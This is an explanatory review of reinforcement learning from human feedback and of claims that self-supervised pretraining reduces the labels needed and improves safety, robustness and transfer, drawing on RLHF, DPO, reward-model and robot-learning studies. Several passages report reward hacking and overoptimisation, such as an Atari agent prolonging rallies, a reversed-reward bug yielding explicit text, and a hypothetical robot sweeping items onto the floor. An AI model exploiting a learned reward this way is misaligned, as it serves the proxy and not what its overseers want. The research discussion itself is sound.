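# Whether pretrained representations improve safety and robustness in reinforcement learning from human feedback

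## How RLHF works and what pretraining is said to add

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (the part that chooses its actions) to increase the reward over time. The reward is easy to define for a board game, which is won or lost, but harder for driving, where travel time, fuel, safety and how passengers feel about the ride all matter and nobody has a formula for weighing them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments instead of a formula. People look at samples of behaviour and pick the ones they prefer, a network learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains with those predictions as its reward.

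*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023; revised December 2025) defines RLHF broadly, as any approach in which human feedback defines the objective of a reinforcement learning agent. This includes the older field of preference-based reinforcement learning, where people compare or rank behaviours, as well as other feedback such as corrections, single ratings and comments in ordinary language. The survey concentrates on a narrower set of methods in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective, the policy learns the objective through a reward model, and people keep giving feedback while the system learns, without the system waiting for them.

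Self-supervised pretraining takes place before RLHF begins. It trains a model on unlabelled data with targets made from the data itself, such as the next word of a text or the next state of a machine. Kaufmann, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Cyber-Physical Systems*, argued that a pretrained system should need fewer human judgments, learn more safely and end up with a more robust reward. Whether this is true depends on where in the RLHF loop a pretrained network can have an effect.

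### The loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the loop its standard modern form:

1. The current policy acts, and the system records what it does.
2. The system takes pairs of short pieces from the recordings and asks a person which is better. One such request is a query.
3. A reward model, which is a network that gives each behaviour a score, trains on all the comparisons gathered so far.
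4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its predicted reward goes up.
5. The changed policy produces new behaviour, and new pairs go to the person.

In their experiments, people compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Besides choosing the clip they preferred, they could rate the two as equal or say they couldn't compare them. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The steps ran in parallel, so the policy kept training while people were still choosing.

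Collecting new comparisons throughout training matters a good deal. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning and did not update the reward model afterwards, it captured only part of the true reward, and the policy optimized that part. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. This happens because the policy's behaviour moves away from what people have judged as the policy changes, a problem known as distribution shift. The harm varies with the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found that a single early batch of comparisons worked as well as continuous collection for teaching a writing style, but for summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons throughout.

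### From choices to numbers

A person's answer to a query is a choice, and the policy needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every behaviour has some underlying reward r, and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, 2 about 88%, and 3 about 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap in points between two players predicting how often one beats the other. For video clips, r is the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in the clip.

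Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each actual choice. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the model scores the preferred behaviour 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred behaviour 1 point below.

The model's predictions depend only on differences in reward. Adding ten points to every behaviour changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and both Christiano and Ziegler rescaled their rewards to an average of zero. The model also assumes that people waver over near ties and almost never get an obvious case wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for more error by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted preference at 95%, however large the difference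 in reward.

Real labels are noisier still. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, and found that even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even without noise, a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. They used only a few thousand human choices to fine-tune a network with 774 million parameters, so nearly all of the network's ability to interpret text must have come from pretraining.

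### The objective for language models

In a language model the behaviour is text: the policy π receives a prompt x and writes an answer y. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers take a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on good examples of the task. They then sample pairs of answers from it, collect human preferences and fit a reward model. Last comes reinforcement learning, with the objective of maximising

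expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference policy would rarely write. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

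This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are only two possible answers, a dull one that the reference policy writes 90% of the time and a good one that it writes 10% of the time, and the good one earns 1 more point of reward. The best policy then writes the good answer 23% of the time with β = 1 and 99.96% of the time with β = 0.1.

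So the reference policy is more than a place to start from. It remains in the solution as a factor, and the reward can only reweight what is already there. An answer with a reference probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, whatever people think of it. At the same time the pull can be weaker than the word "penalty" suggests. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles, and at that setting one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability, relative to the others, by about 22,000. (That is the theoretical optimum. In a test with a known reward, their policies were still well short of it after two million practice texts, and longer training closed most of the gap.)

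The penalty preserves some variety in the answers and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is still accurate. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they had asked people to judge only style. Without the penalty, the policy trained on a stand-in reward for positive sentiment degenerated into strings of repeated words.

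Keeping a model close to its pretrained version does not determine which behaviour training encourages. During one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, but training still pushed the model towards natural language. Labellers had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so by the time the researchers woke up, the model was producing only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

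Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the reward as β log(π / π_ref) plus a term in Z(x), which cancels because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses this result to train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it keeps the reference policy in the loss, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also explains.

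### Two traditions

RLHF for games and robots began without pretrained networks. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the first clips came from an untrained policy with random parameters. For the Atari video games, they "pretrained" the reward model before the policy started to learn, but only on the first batch of human comparisons. Starting from scratch worked surprisingly well. With 700 human queries per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, and 900 queries, answered in under an hour, were enough to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Atari was harder. With 5,500 queries, the agents learned a fair amount on most of the seven games, but with human labels they never got past the first level of Q*bert.

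RLHF for language models has used a pretrained model since the work of Ziegler and colleagues, and probably has to. An untrained network picks words at random, so a person comparing two of its outputs has no basis for choosing. Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict web text, as both the starting policy and the body of the reward model, which needed one new layer to output a score. They reasoned that a reward model has to understand language. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 86 to 88% of cases, and 20,000 comparisons did no better. For summaries, the researchers used 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because labellers in a hurry used copying as a quick test of accuracy and the pretrained reward model learned to reward it.

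These two sets of results don't show how much pretraining helps. The tasks are unrelated, Christiano and colleagues tried no pretrained network, and Ziegler and colleagues started every policy from the same pretrained one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists pretraining as an optional "Step 0" of RLHF, which is fair as a definition because the RLHF loop can run without pretraining.

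### The position paper and its five claims

Kaufmann, Bengs and Hüllermeier wanted to use pretraining in the first of these traditions. They presented their paper at a conference in Hamburg in March 2023, and Springer published it in 2024. It concerns cyber-physical systems, which are computer-controlled machines that sense and act in the physical world, such as vehicles, robots, heating systems and power grids. A reward model for such a machine often has to work from raw sensor data, which is difficult.

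Their example is a self-driving car. Its camera produces a grid of pixel values, but a passenger cares about how close the car came to the cyclist. A reward model that starts from pixels must learn to recognise cyclists and judge distances using only a person's choices between clips. If another network has already learned to turn the pixels into the positions of other cars and pedestrians, the reward model only has to learn which positions people dislike. Such a set of internal features is called a representation, and a network can learn one from unlabelled recordings of driving. The slides of the talk of the same title summarise this approach as "Learn concepts first, then preferences" (Kaufmann, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2023).

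A model pretrained on text may learn something about human preferences as well as concepts. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues gives the example of a model that learns to complete a sentence about Frank, who was mad because his vacuum robot broke the vase. By learning to predict such sentences, a model may pick up that people prefer robots that don't break things. Driving footage could teach a network to locate a cyclist, but it would teach it little about how people feel about hitting one.

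The position paper makes five claims for pretraining:

- Fewer queries: a reward model that starts from a good representation can become accurate with fewer human labels.
- Safety: a world model, which is a network that predicts what the environment will do next, can generate dangerous behaviour for people to judge, so that no real machine has to carry it out.
- Robustness: generated behaviour can include rare situations that ordinary experience seldom contains, which should make the learned reward hold in more of them.
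- Reward exploration: a policy can practise inside the world model at finding behaviours whose human rating is still uncertain, and then seek them out in reality.
- Transfer: a representation or world model from one task stays valid for any other task with the same dynamics, so a system can learn the new task's reward faster.

In this list, "safety" refers to avoiding accidents during training (according to one slide, imagined crashes do not hurt), not to how the finished system behaves. The claims about fewer queries and transfer require only a representation, but those about safety, robustness and reward exploration require a world model good enough to produce behaviour worth judging. A result that supports the first two claims may therefore have no bearing on the other three.

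Kaufmann and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They support the claim about fewer queries with an existing RLHF result, and the claim about generated queries with some initial work. They argue for the reward exploration claim by analogy with a method that seeks out unfamiliar states, and for the transfer claim by analogy with reinforcement learning without human feedback. They are accordingly careful to say that they "expect" these benefits and to write of "potential". The paper presents language models as a success story for RLHF and self-supervised learning, but its five claims are about machines with sensors and motors.

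## What counts as pretrained, and compared with what

In their position paper, Kaufmann and colleagues use "pretraining" for both learning to describe a machine's state and learning to predict its next state. Other researchers use the word for a robot that has learned to copy human demonstrations, a language model trained on web text, or a reward model already trained on many votes on internet comments. These networks are used at different points in the RLHF loop, so a result about one may not apply to another.

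### Four things to pretrain

A **state encoder** turns raw observations into a representation, and its training target determines what that representation keeps. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveys the usual targets. An encoder trained to reconstruct the whole image keeps nearly everything, relevant or not. An encoder trained on inverse dynamics (working out which action led from one observation to the next) filters out whatever the machine can't control, and sometimes filters out too much. This could be a problem for reward learning. For example, a car doesn't control the cyclist in front of it, so the encoder might discard the cyclist even though a passenger cares about them. The policy and the reward model both process the same observations, so an encoder can initialise either or both.

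A **world model** is mainly used to generate behaviour, so it doesn't have to initialise either network. But training one also produces an encoder, and a study that reuses this encoder may be measuring the benefit of better features rather than better predictions.

A **policy that already behaves in some way** can come from training on demonstrations, on text or with a curiosity bonus. The curiosity bonus requires no task and rewards the policy for reaching situations that its own model predicted badly. Xie and colleagues describe a known failure of this method, the "noisy TV" problem, in which the policy gets stuck on something random that never becomes predictable. The pretrained network can initialise the policy and also the reward model, as GPT-2 did for Ziegler and colleagues. Kaufmann and colleagues' survey of RLHF gives two examples. Abramson and colleagues trained a policy partly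 on demonstrations and then built the reward model on top of it. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model policy on demonstrations, but started the reward model directly from a smaller pretrained model.

Finally, a **reward model** can train on data that resembles preferences before it trains on real labels. This step initialises only the reward model. According to the same survey, Askell and colleagues used rated Reddit comments, preferred answers on Stack Overflow and reverted Wikipedia edits. The votes and reversions are human judgments that happen to be free, so this is not strictly self-supervised pretraining. If the reward model then needs fewer expensive labels, it is because these free ones have replaced some of them.

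### The choice of baseline

The natural comparison is with a network trained from scratch, but the result depends on how good that network is. In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) used vision models trained only on standard image datasets as encoders in four groups of simulated environments. The resulting policies could match or beat policies that received the simulator's exact state. Later that year, *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* compared frozen pretrained encoders with a carefully designed from-scratch method, which was competitive in most settings and sometimes better. Earlier studies had used simpler from-scratch methods, so some of the advantage they reported for pretraining probably came from weak baselines.

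A frozen random encoder is a useful baseline. Its weights are random and never change, but it still turns each image into a stable list of numbers. If it does as well as a pretrained encoder, the content of the pretraining didn't matter. Xie and colleagues report that for curiosity-driven exploration, random encoders were sufficient for good performance during training but learned features generalised better, a difference that training performance alone would not have shown.

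Varying the pretraining data shows whether its match to the task matters. Kadavath, Paradis and Yao (2021), in *Pretraining & Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on three simulated tasks: a running "cheetah", a walker and an arm that reaches for a ball. They pretrained encoders either on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or on inverse dynamics in one of the three environments. They averaged each result over three random seeds. Inverse-dynamics pretraining in the same environment beat random initialisation on all three tasks. Pretraining in either of the other two environments made the cheetah perform worse than no pretraining. ImageNet pretraining added more than 200 points to the arm's final score, did not help the cheetah, and lowered the walker's final score.

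There is also the question of what else the same budget could have bought. In those experiments, inverse-dynamics pretraining used 200,000 steps in the simulator, on top of the 80,000 steps of reinforcement learning that followed. When Kadavath and colleagues made both stages share a total of 80,000 steps, the results were inconclusive. (The pretraining was also feebler, since with 20,000 steps of data the network got a tenth as many weight updates as before.)

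Human labels are the scarce resource in RLHF, so the fair comparison is between pretraining and spending the same amount on more labels. This comparison can be hard for pretraining to win. In Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment, halving the number of queries would have saved less than half an hour of human time. Pretraining is easier to justify if each judgment requires an expert, or if one pretrained network serves many tasks.

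Even with a sensible baseline, results depend heavily on the setting. Xie and colleagues describe one study in which ImageNet features performed very well on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand, but poorly on the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes the cheetah and walker tasks. Parisi and colleagues reported good results on both after examining the choice of dataset, data augmentation and network layers. In 2022, Xie and colleagues complained that much of the research used different experimental settings, and they knew of only one benchmark for pretraining in deep reinforcement learning.

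### Language models: pretrained on what?

Training from scratch is no longer a useful baseline with language models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested different starting points for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A pretrained policy without supervised fine-tuning was "clearly incapable". The experiment didn't include a randomly initialised policy, which would presumably have done worse.

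Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They proved that training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. If V is the variance of those scores, the time needed to gain a given amount of reward grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in V raises this minimum time tenfold. An untrained network writes strings of random words, which a sensible reward model would score about equally, so the network would have almost nothing to learn from.

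So for language models, the practical question is which pretraining helps, and the choice can make a large difference. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on several open models and tested how often they picked the best of four answers. On mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat those built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The starting model also affects which values a reward model favours. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences between reward models built on different base models, even when the researchers trained the reward models themselves and controlled for the source and quantity of preference data.

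### A crossed experiment

Most of the control studies above used a programmed reward, so pretraining could affect only the policy network. RLHF also uses a reward model, and pretraining one of these networks can change how much it helps to pretrain the other. A proper test therefore needs every combination of starting points for the two networks.

A hypothetical robot learns to clear a table. Each version gets the same 500 human labels, and the researchers also have a true reward that they never use in training. The numbers below are invented, and all scores are on the same scale.

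| Reward model starts from | Policy starts from | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random weights | Random weights | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Random weights | Pretraining | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Pretraining | Random weights | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Pretraining only the policy raises the learned reward from 4.0 to 7.0 but lowers the true reward from 3.0 to 2.0. For example, a reward model trained from scratch might have learned only that people like an empty table. A clumsy policy would put away a few cups, but a more capable one would sweep everything onto the floor, which is a case of reward overoptimisation. With a pretrained reward model, which can distinguish the floor from the cupboard, the same policy pretraining raises the true reward by 1.5.

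Pretraining the policy gives an average gain of 0.25, which doesn't match the effect in either case. A study that pretrained both networks at once would show a gain of 2.0 but not where it came from. If a study reported only the learned reward, the worst of the four robots would appear to be the best.

Varying the number of labels then shows whether more labels could replace pretraining the reward model. Suppose that with 5,000 labels, the reward model trained from scratch also brought the pretrained policy to a true reward of 5.0. Pretraining the reward model would have saved 4,500 labels. If the true reward instead stayed at 2.0, the extra labels would not have made up for the lack of pretraining.

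Scoring a policy requires a reward that was not used in training. This is easy in a simulator, where researchers can keep the programmed reward hidden until training ends. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues call this the rollout method and warn that it is often impossible in areas such as medicine or driving, where testing a policy by running it may hurt someone. For language models, researchers have to collect new human judgments or use another reward model in their place.

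Checking a reward model's accuracy takes less work, but accuracy alone doesn't show how useful the model will be for training. Razin and colleagues built a reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them all similar scores. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with several less accurate models.

The same researchers came close to a crossed experiment. They trained several language models with each of four public reward models, ran every combination three times, and measured both the learned and the true reward. Which reward model worked best depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B produced the largest rise in learned reward without a matching rise in true reward, much as in the invented table. But the four reward models differed in far more than their pretraining, the experiment did not vary the number of labels, and the "true" reward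 came from another reward model, ArmoRM.

Malik and colleagues found a similar dependence when they used 17 reward models to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B, with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well, provided they came from the same lineage as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the policy, even when their benchmark scores were high. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct has the same base model as Tulu 3 8B and differs from it only in post-training, so a mismatch in pretraining would not explain the failure of reward models built on it.

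Seeds matter because reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run. If the true rewards in the table are averages over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between seeds, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 0.8, and the fall from 3.0 to 2.0 could easily be due to chance. Twelve seeds would halve the standard error. The repetitions should include retraining the reward model on a new sample of labels. Razin and colleagues repeated only the policy training in their crossed experiment because the public reward models were fixed, so their error bars leave out variation from reward model training.

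### Other explanations for a gain

A pretrained network is often larger as well. Malik and colleagues found that larger reward models scored higher, which they expected because the larger base models were stronger. Ideally only the starting weights would differ, but this isn't always practical. Kadavath and colleagues had to use a different architecture for ImageNet, with its own randomly initialised baseline, so the raw scores from their two kinds of pretraining can't be compared directly.

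General capability is harder to remove from the comparison. The Qwen-based reward models that excelled at judging mathematics were built on models that were already good at mathematics. That skill is useful, but it is little evidence of how well the reward models learned what people want. Most of the policy's final score can also come from abilities it had before RLHF. Tulu 3 8B averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO, and PPO with most of the well-matched reward models raised that to about 60.3, the score of a version trained with DPO. An experiment should therefore measure each policy before RLHF and report the gain as well as the final score.

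Pretraining data may also include the prompts later used to test a model. To guard against this, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their benchmark from unreleased human prompts and checked all their prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the older RewardBench, but the drop doesn't measure contamination, because the new benchmark also has harder questions and four answers to choose from instead of two.

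Tuning effort is the easiest of these to overlook. Researchers usually train a reward model for one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, yet eight of the eighteen best reward models trained by Malik and colleagues had made two. If researchers tune such settings for the pretrained network but leave the baseline on its defaults, they will credit pretraining with any gains from tuning. The pretrained network and the baseline need the same number of tuning attempts, and researchers should choose the settings without looking at the true reward used to compare the two.

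## Transfer, or learning a new reward from fewer labels

A system's query sample complexity is the number of queries it needs to learn a reward to a given accuracy. Two of the five claims by Kaufmann and colleagues are that pretraining should lower this number on the first task and that it should lower it again on each later task. Whether the number falls again on later tasks depends on what the system carries over from one task to the next.

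### What can transfer

Suppose a company has trained a self-driving car to suit one passenger. The company has a representation of traffic, a learned reward, a policy and perhaps a world model.

Two tasks have the same dynamics if the same action in the same situation has the same consequences. If a second passenger wants a gentler ride, the dynamics haven't changed, so the company can keep the representation and the world model and needs labels only for the new reward. Snow does change the dynamics, so a world model that learned on dry roads will predict that the car stops sooner than it does. The representation may transfer better, because a cyclist's position matters just as much in the snow.

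A learned reward depends on what people want, so it can still apply when the dynamics change. The first passenger dislikes near misses as much in a heavy car as in a light one. If the new car's sensors produce similar inputs, the company could reuse that passenger's reward without asking any new questions, but it would be the wrong reward for the second passenger.

A policy depends on both the dynamics and the reward, so it needs more training when either changes, although the old policy may still be a good starting point. The position paper claims transfer only for representations and world models, and only while the dynamics stay the same. Some of the experiments relevant to this claim also transfer part of a reward.

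### How good features save labels

The argument for a saving has three premises:

- The features contain whatever people's preferences depend on.
- The preferences are a simple function of the features, so a few labels are enough to fit it.
- The features stay valid on the next task.

The simplest useful function is a weighted sum, r = θ · φ, where φ turns a behaviour into d numbers (the features) and θ is a list of d weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this case. They note that for a language model, φ is usually the pretrained network without its last layer. Their analysis keeps φ fixed and fits only θ, using n comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the standard fit then satisfies

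‖θ_est − θ_true‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here C is a constant, and the subscript Σ means the error is measured on the pairs people compared. The square of the left-hand side is the mean squared error in the predicted reward difference over those pairs.

Suppose one encoder produces 1,000 features and another, pretrained, produces 50. With C set to 1 and the log term ignored (it is about 3 for δ = 0.05), 500 comparisons give a bound of √(1,000/500) = 1.41 for the first encoder and √(50/500) = 0.32 for the second. An error of 1.41 could move the prediction for an even choice from 50% to 80%, while an error of 0.32 could move it to 58%. To bring the bound down to 0.1, the first encoder needs 100,000 comparisons and the second needs 5,000. The first needs 20 times as many comparisons for any given bound because it has 20 times as many features, and halving the bound takes four times as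 many comparisons for either encoder.

The twentyfold saving comes from comparing two guarantees, so the real saving could be quite different. A network that learns from scratch has no fixed d, and it may need far fewer labels than its size suggests. Christiano and colleagues taught simulated robots with 700 queries, using reward models with many more than 700 parameters.

A small error on the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which a policy that always picks the highest estimated reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best policy's reward on average, no matter how many comparisons it has. This happens because a behaviour that few comparisons cover may get a high estimate by mistake. A pessimistic method, which lowers the estimated rewards of poorly covered behaviours, restores the √(d/n) rate if the comparisons cover good behaviour well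 enough. Using fewer features reduces the number of weights to learn, but people still have to compare the right behaviours.

### When the features leave something out

The bound assumes that the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features. If it isn't, even the best possible weights leave some error ε, and the total becomes roughly

C · √(d/n) + ε

More labels shrink only the first term. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, give a bound of this form for the performance of a policy built on pretrained features. Its fixed term is the loss that remains when the pretrained policy receives a perfect description of the task. The other term falls with the number of comparisons, but it grows if the compared clips hardly differ in some feature. (People who only ever compare clips of a car at 50 km/h reveal nothing about the speed they prefer.)

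In the earlier example, suppose the 50 pretrained features leave an error of 0.3, while the 1,000 features leave none. With 500 comparisons, the pretrained encoder's total error is 0.62, compared with 1.41 for the other encoder. The two errors are equal at about 6,700 comparisons. With 100,000, the pretrained encoder's error is 0.32 and the other's is 0.10. Whether the same pretraining appears to help or hurt therefore depends on how many labels the experiment uses.

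Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that a car could use an internal camera to judge the passenger's mood and adapt its driving. If the company pretrains the car's encoder to predict the motion of the car and the traffic around it, the encoder may discard information about the passenger, which doesn't help with this prediction. Two clips with the same motion would then have identical features, even if one passenger is relaxed and the other is gripping the seat. The reward model would give both clips the same score and predict a 50% chance that people prefer the relaxed one. If people prefer it 95% of the time, the average loss per pair would stay at 0.69 however many labels were collected, while a model that could detect the discomfort would reach 0.20.

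The failure may be hard to spot, because discomfort often coincides with hard braking, which the features do contain. The reward model would learn that hard braking is bad, which would work well for most passengers but not for one who feels ill on a gently winding road. To fix this, the company can pretrain on a target that includes the cabin, such as the next image from the internal camera, or it can use the human labels to fine-tune the encoder, which still receives the camera's pixels. Fine-tuning loses some of the saving in labels, because they then have to teach the encoder a new feature.

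A small project in 2020 tested directly whether a network's features encode a preference, using agents trained in the presence of a simulated human. In a grid world, the agent collected apples, and the human switched on an electric fence if it took too many. With 50 labelled examples, a predictor built on part of the agent's network judged the human's limit better than one trained from scratch on the raw observations. In the video game Doom, the predictor had to identify which of two characters the simulated human was attacking. Using the agent's network gave no advantage there, and the team abandoned the idea. One possible reason is that the method only works when the preference is too subtle to learn easily from the observations, but important enough to the agent's own task that the agent has learned it.

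### Learning the dynamics alongside the reward

The RLHF result that Kaufmann and colleagues cited for their claim about fewer queries came from work led by Katherine Metcalf at Apple. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, called Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics (REED). REED trains the reward model on two targets. The model encodes the current state and action, and a simple layer uses this encoding to predict the encoding of the next state. A linear layer uses the same encoding to predict the reward. Every step the robot takes is a training example for next-state prediction, so the encoder learns from far more data than the labelled pairs.

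The researchers added REED to PEBBLE, a preference-learning method that begins with unsupervised exploration. A program labeled each pair of clips by comparing their true rewards. The scores below are averages over ten runs, scaled so that 1 is the performance of a policy trained on the true reward. The table shows the better of REED's two versions for each task.

| Simulated task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
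|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker, walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Quadruped, walking | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

With 50 labels, REED did much better than PEBBLE. On these averages, REED with 50 labels did as well as existing methods with 500 only on the quadruped, although the paper's abstract claims this for all three tasks. The walker could be a tie, given how much the runs varied, but REED fell short on the cheetah. In the detailed results, REED reaches 65% of the true-reward performance on the quadruped. The abstract gives 83%, which the detailed results list for a rival method, Meta-Reward-Net.

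The tenfold saving has better support when the robot has to work from camera images, which is also where Kaufmann and colleagues expected pretraining to matter most. Here REED with a tenth of the labels beat PEBBLE on all the locomotion tasks. In one comparison it reached 53% with 50 labels, against 36% for PEBBLE with 500. (On the cheetah this means little, because neither method learned to run properly from images.)

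In a control experiment that helps explain why REED works, Metcalf and colleagues replaced next-state prediction with a self-supervised target based on altered copies of the images. On the walker, adding this target to PEBBLE quadrupled its score with 1,000 labels but made no difference with 50. So with very few labels, self-supervision helped only when it taught the encoder about the dynamics.

REED helped less with a robot arm. On a button-pressing task, it raised the score from 0.37 to 0.49 with 2,500 labels and made no difference with 10,000. One version also collapsed on these tasks. Its encoder learned to give every state the same encoding, which is easy to predict but contains no information about the state. The researchers attributed the collapse to the observations looking very similar.

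REED's results are good evidence that knowledge of the dynamics reduces the number of labels needed. They don't test transfer, because REED learns its features during the task and these experiments didn't reuse them on another one.

### One pretraining, several tasks

Yang and colleagues come much closer to such a test. For each simulated body, they pretrained networks on five million steps of exploration data without rewards, then used the same networks for four tasks. The walker, for instance, had to stand, walk, run or do flips. The dynamics stay the same while the desired behaviour changes, as the transfer claim requires.

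The method represents a task as a vector z. One pretrained network turns each state into a vector of the same length. Another predicts which states the robot will visit later if it takes a certain action and then pursues task z. A policy takes z as input and chooses actions to carry out that task. To learn a preference, the method searches for the z that lies close to the clips people preferred and far from the clips they rejected. If the networks stay frozen, the search is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A second version fine-tunes the networks during the search.

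The table gives average scores over the four tasks for each body. The maximum on a single task is about 1,000. Each method received 2,000 comparisons, again generated by a program. OPRL, which learns an ordinary reward model and chooses its own queries, was the strongest of the five rival methods on these three bodies.

| Body | OPRL | Pretrained, frozen | Pretrained, fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
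| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass | 338 | 69 | 571 |

The frozen networks did well on the walker and badly on the point mass, a dot that has to reach a goal in one of four rooms. Fine-tuning with the same comparisons improved every average, so the fixed features had limited performance. Even fine-tuning did not help with the bottom right room, where the score was 6. The exploration data rarely covered that room, and the networks had learned little about it.

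On the quadruped tasks, reducing comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the fine-tuned system's performance by only about 10%. This is the strongest evidence so far that pretraining once can let a system learn several rewards from few labels each.

Part of the advantage comes from the new way of using preferences. When the researchers kept the pretrained networks but added a conventional reward model, the score fell to 601 on the walker and 714 on the quadruped. Both scores are still higher than OPRL's, which suggests that pretraining helps even without the new training method. The comparison doesn't prove this, because OPRL also trains its policy differently.

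The advantage was less clear with labels from real people. On one dataset for a simulated hand turning a pen, the method scored 70, against 76 for a rival method, DPPO. On a second pen dataset, it scored 89 against 75. When a robot arm had to press a button, the method succeeded 71% of the time and the best rival 70%. The researchers suspect that the first pen dataset was too small to pretrain on well.

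### Reusing labels from earlier tasks

A reward model can also be pretrained on preferences from earlier tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) does this with meta-learning, then adapts the model to a new task with a few queries. Training repeatedly picks an earlier task, updates the model for a few steps on some of that task's labels, and tests it on the rest. It then adjusts the starting weights so that those few steps would have improved the test results more, which produces a reward model that doesn't fit any particular task at first but adapts quickly.

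This approach can save labels even if the preferences change, provided that the new task resembles the old ones. If the earlier tasks have known rewards, a program can label them. If people labeled them, the method reduces the total number of labels people must provide only after it has been used on enough new tasks.

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) also used knowledge from captions. A vision-language embedding model learns from captioned images to place an image near text that describes it. Someone can then describe a robot's task in words, and the model scores each camera frame by how close it is to the description, which provides a rough reward. On its own, this reward was too noisy for the robot arm to achieve any meaningful success.

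ROVED uses the embedding model to label pairs of clips and checks each label against the reward model's prediction. It keeps the labels that roughly agree, reverses those that disagree very strongly, and sends some of the cases in between to an oracle, which can be a person or a more powerful model. It then uses the oracle's answers to train the reward model and two small layers on top of the embedding model, which remains frozen.

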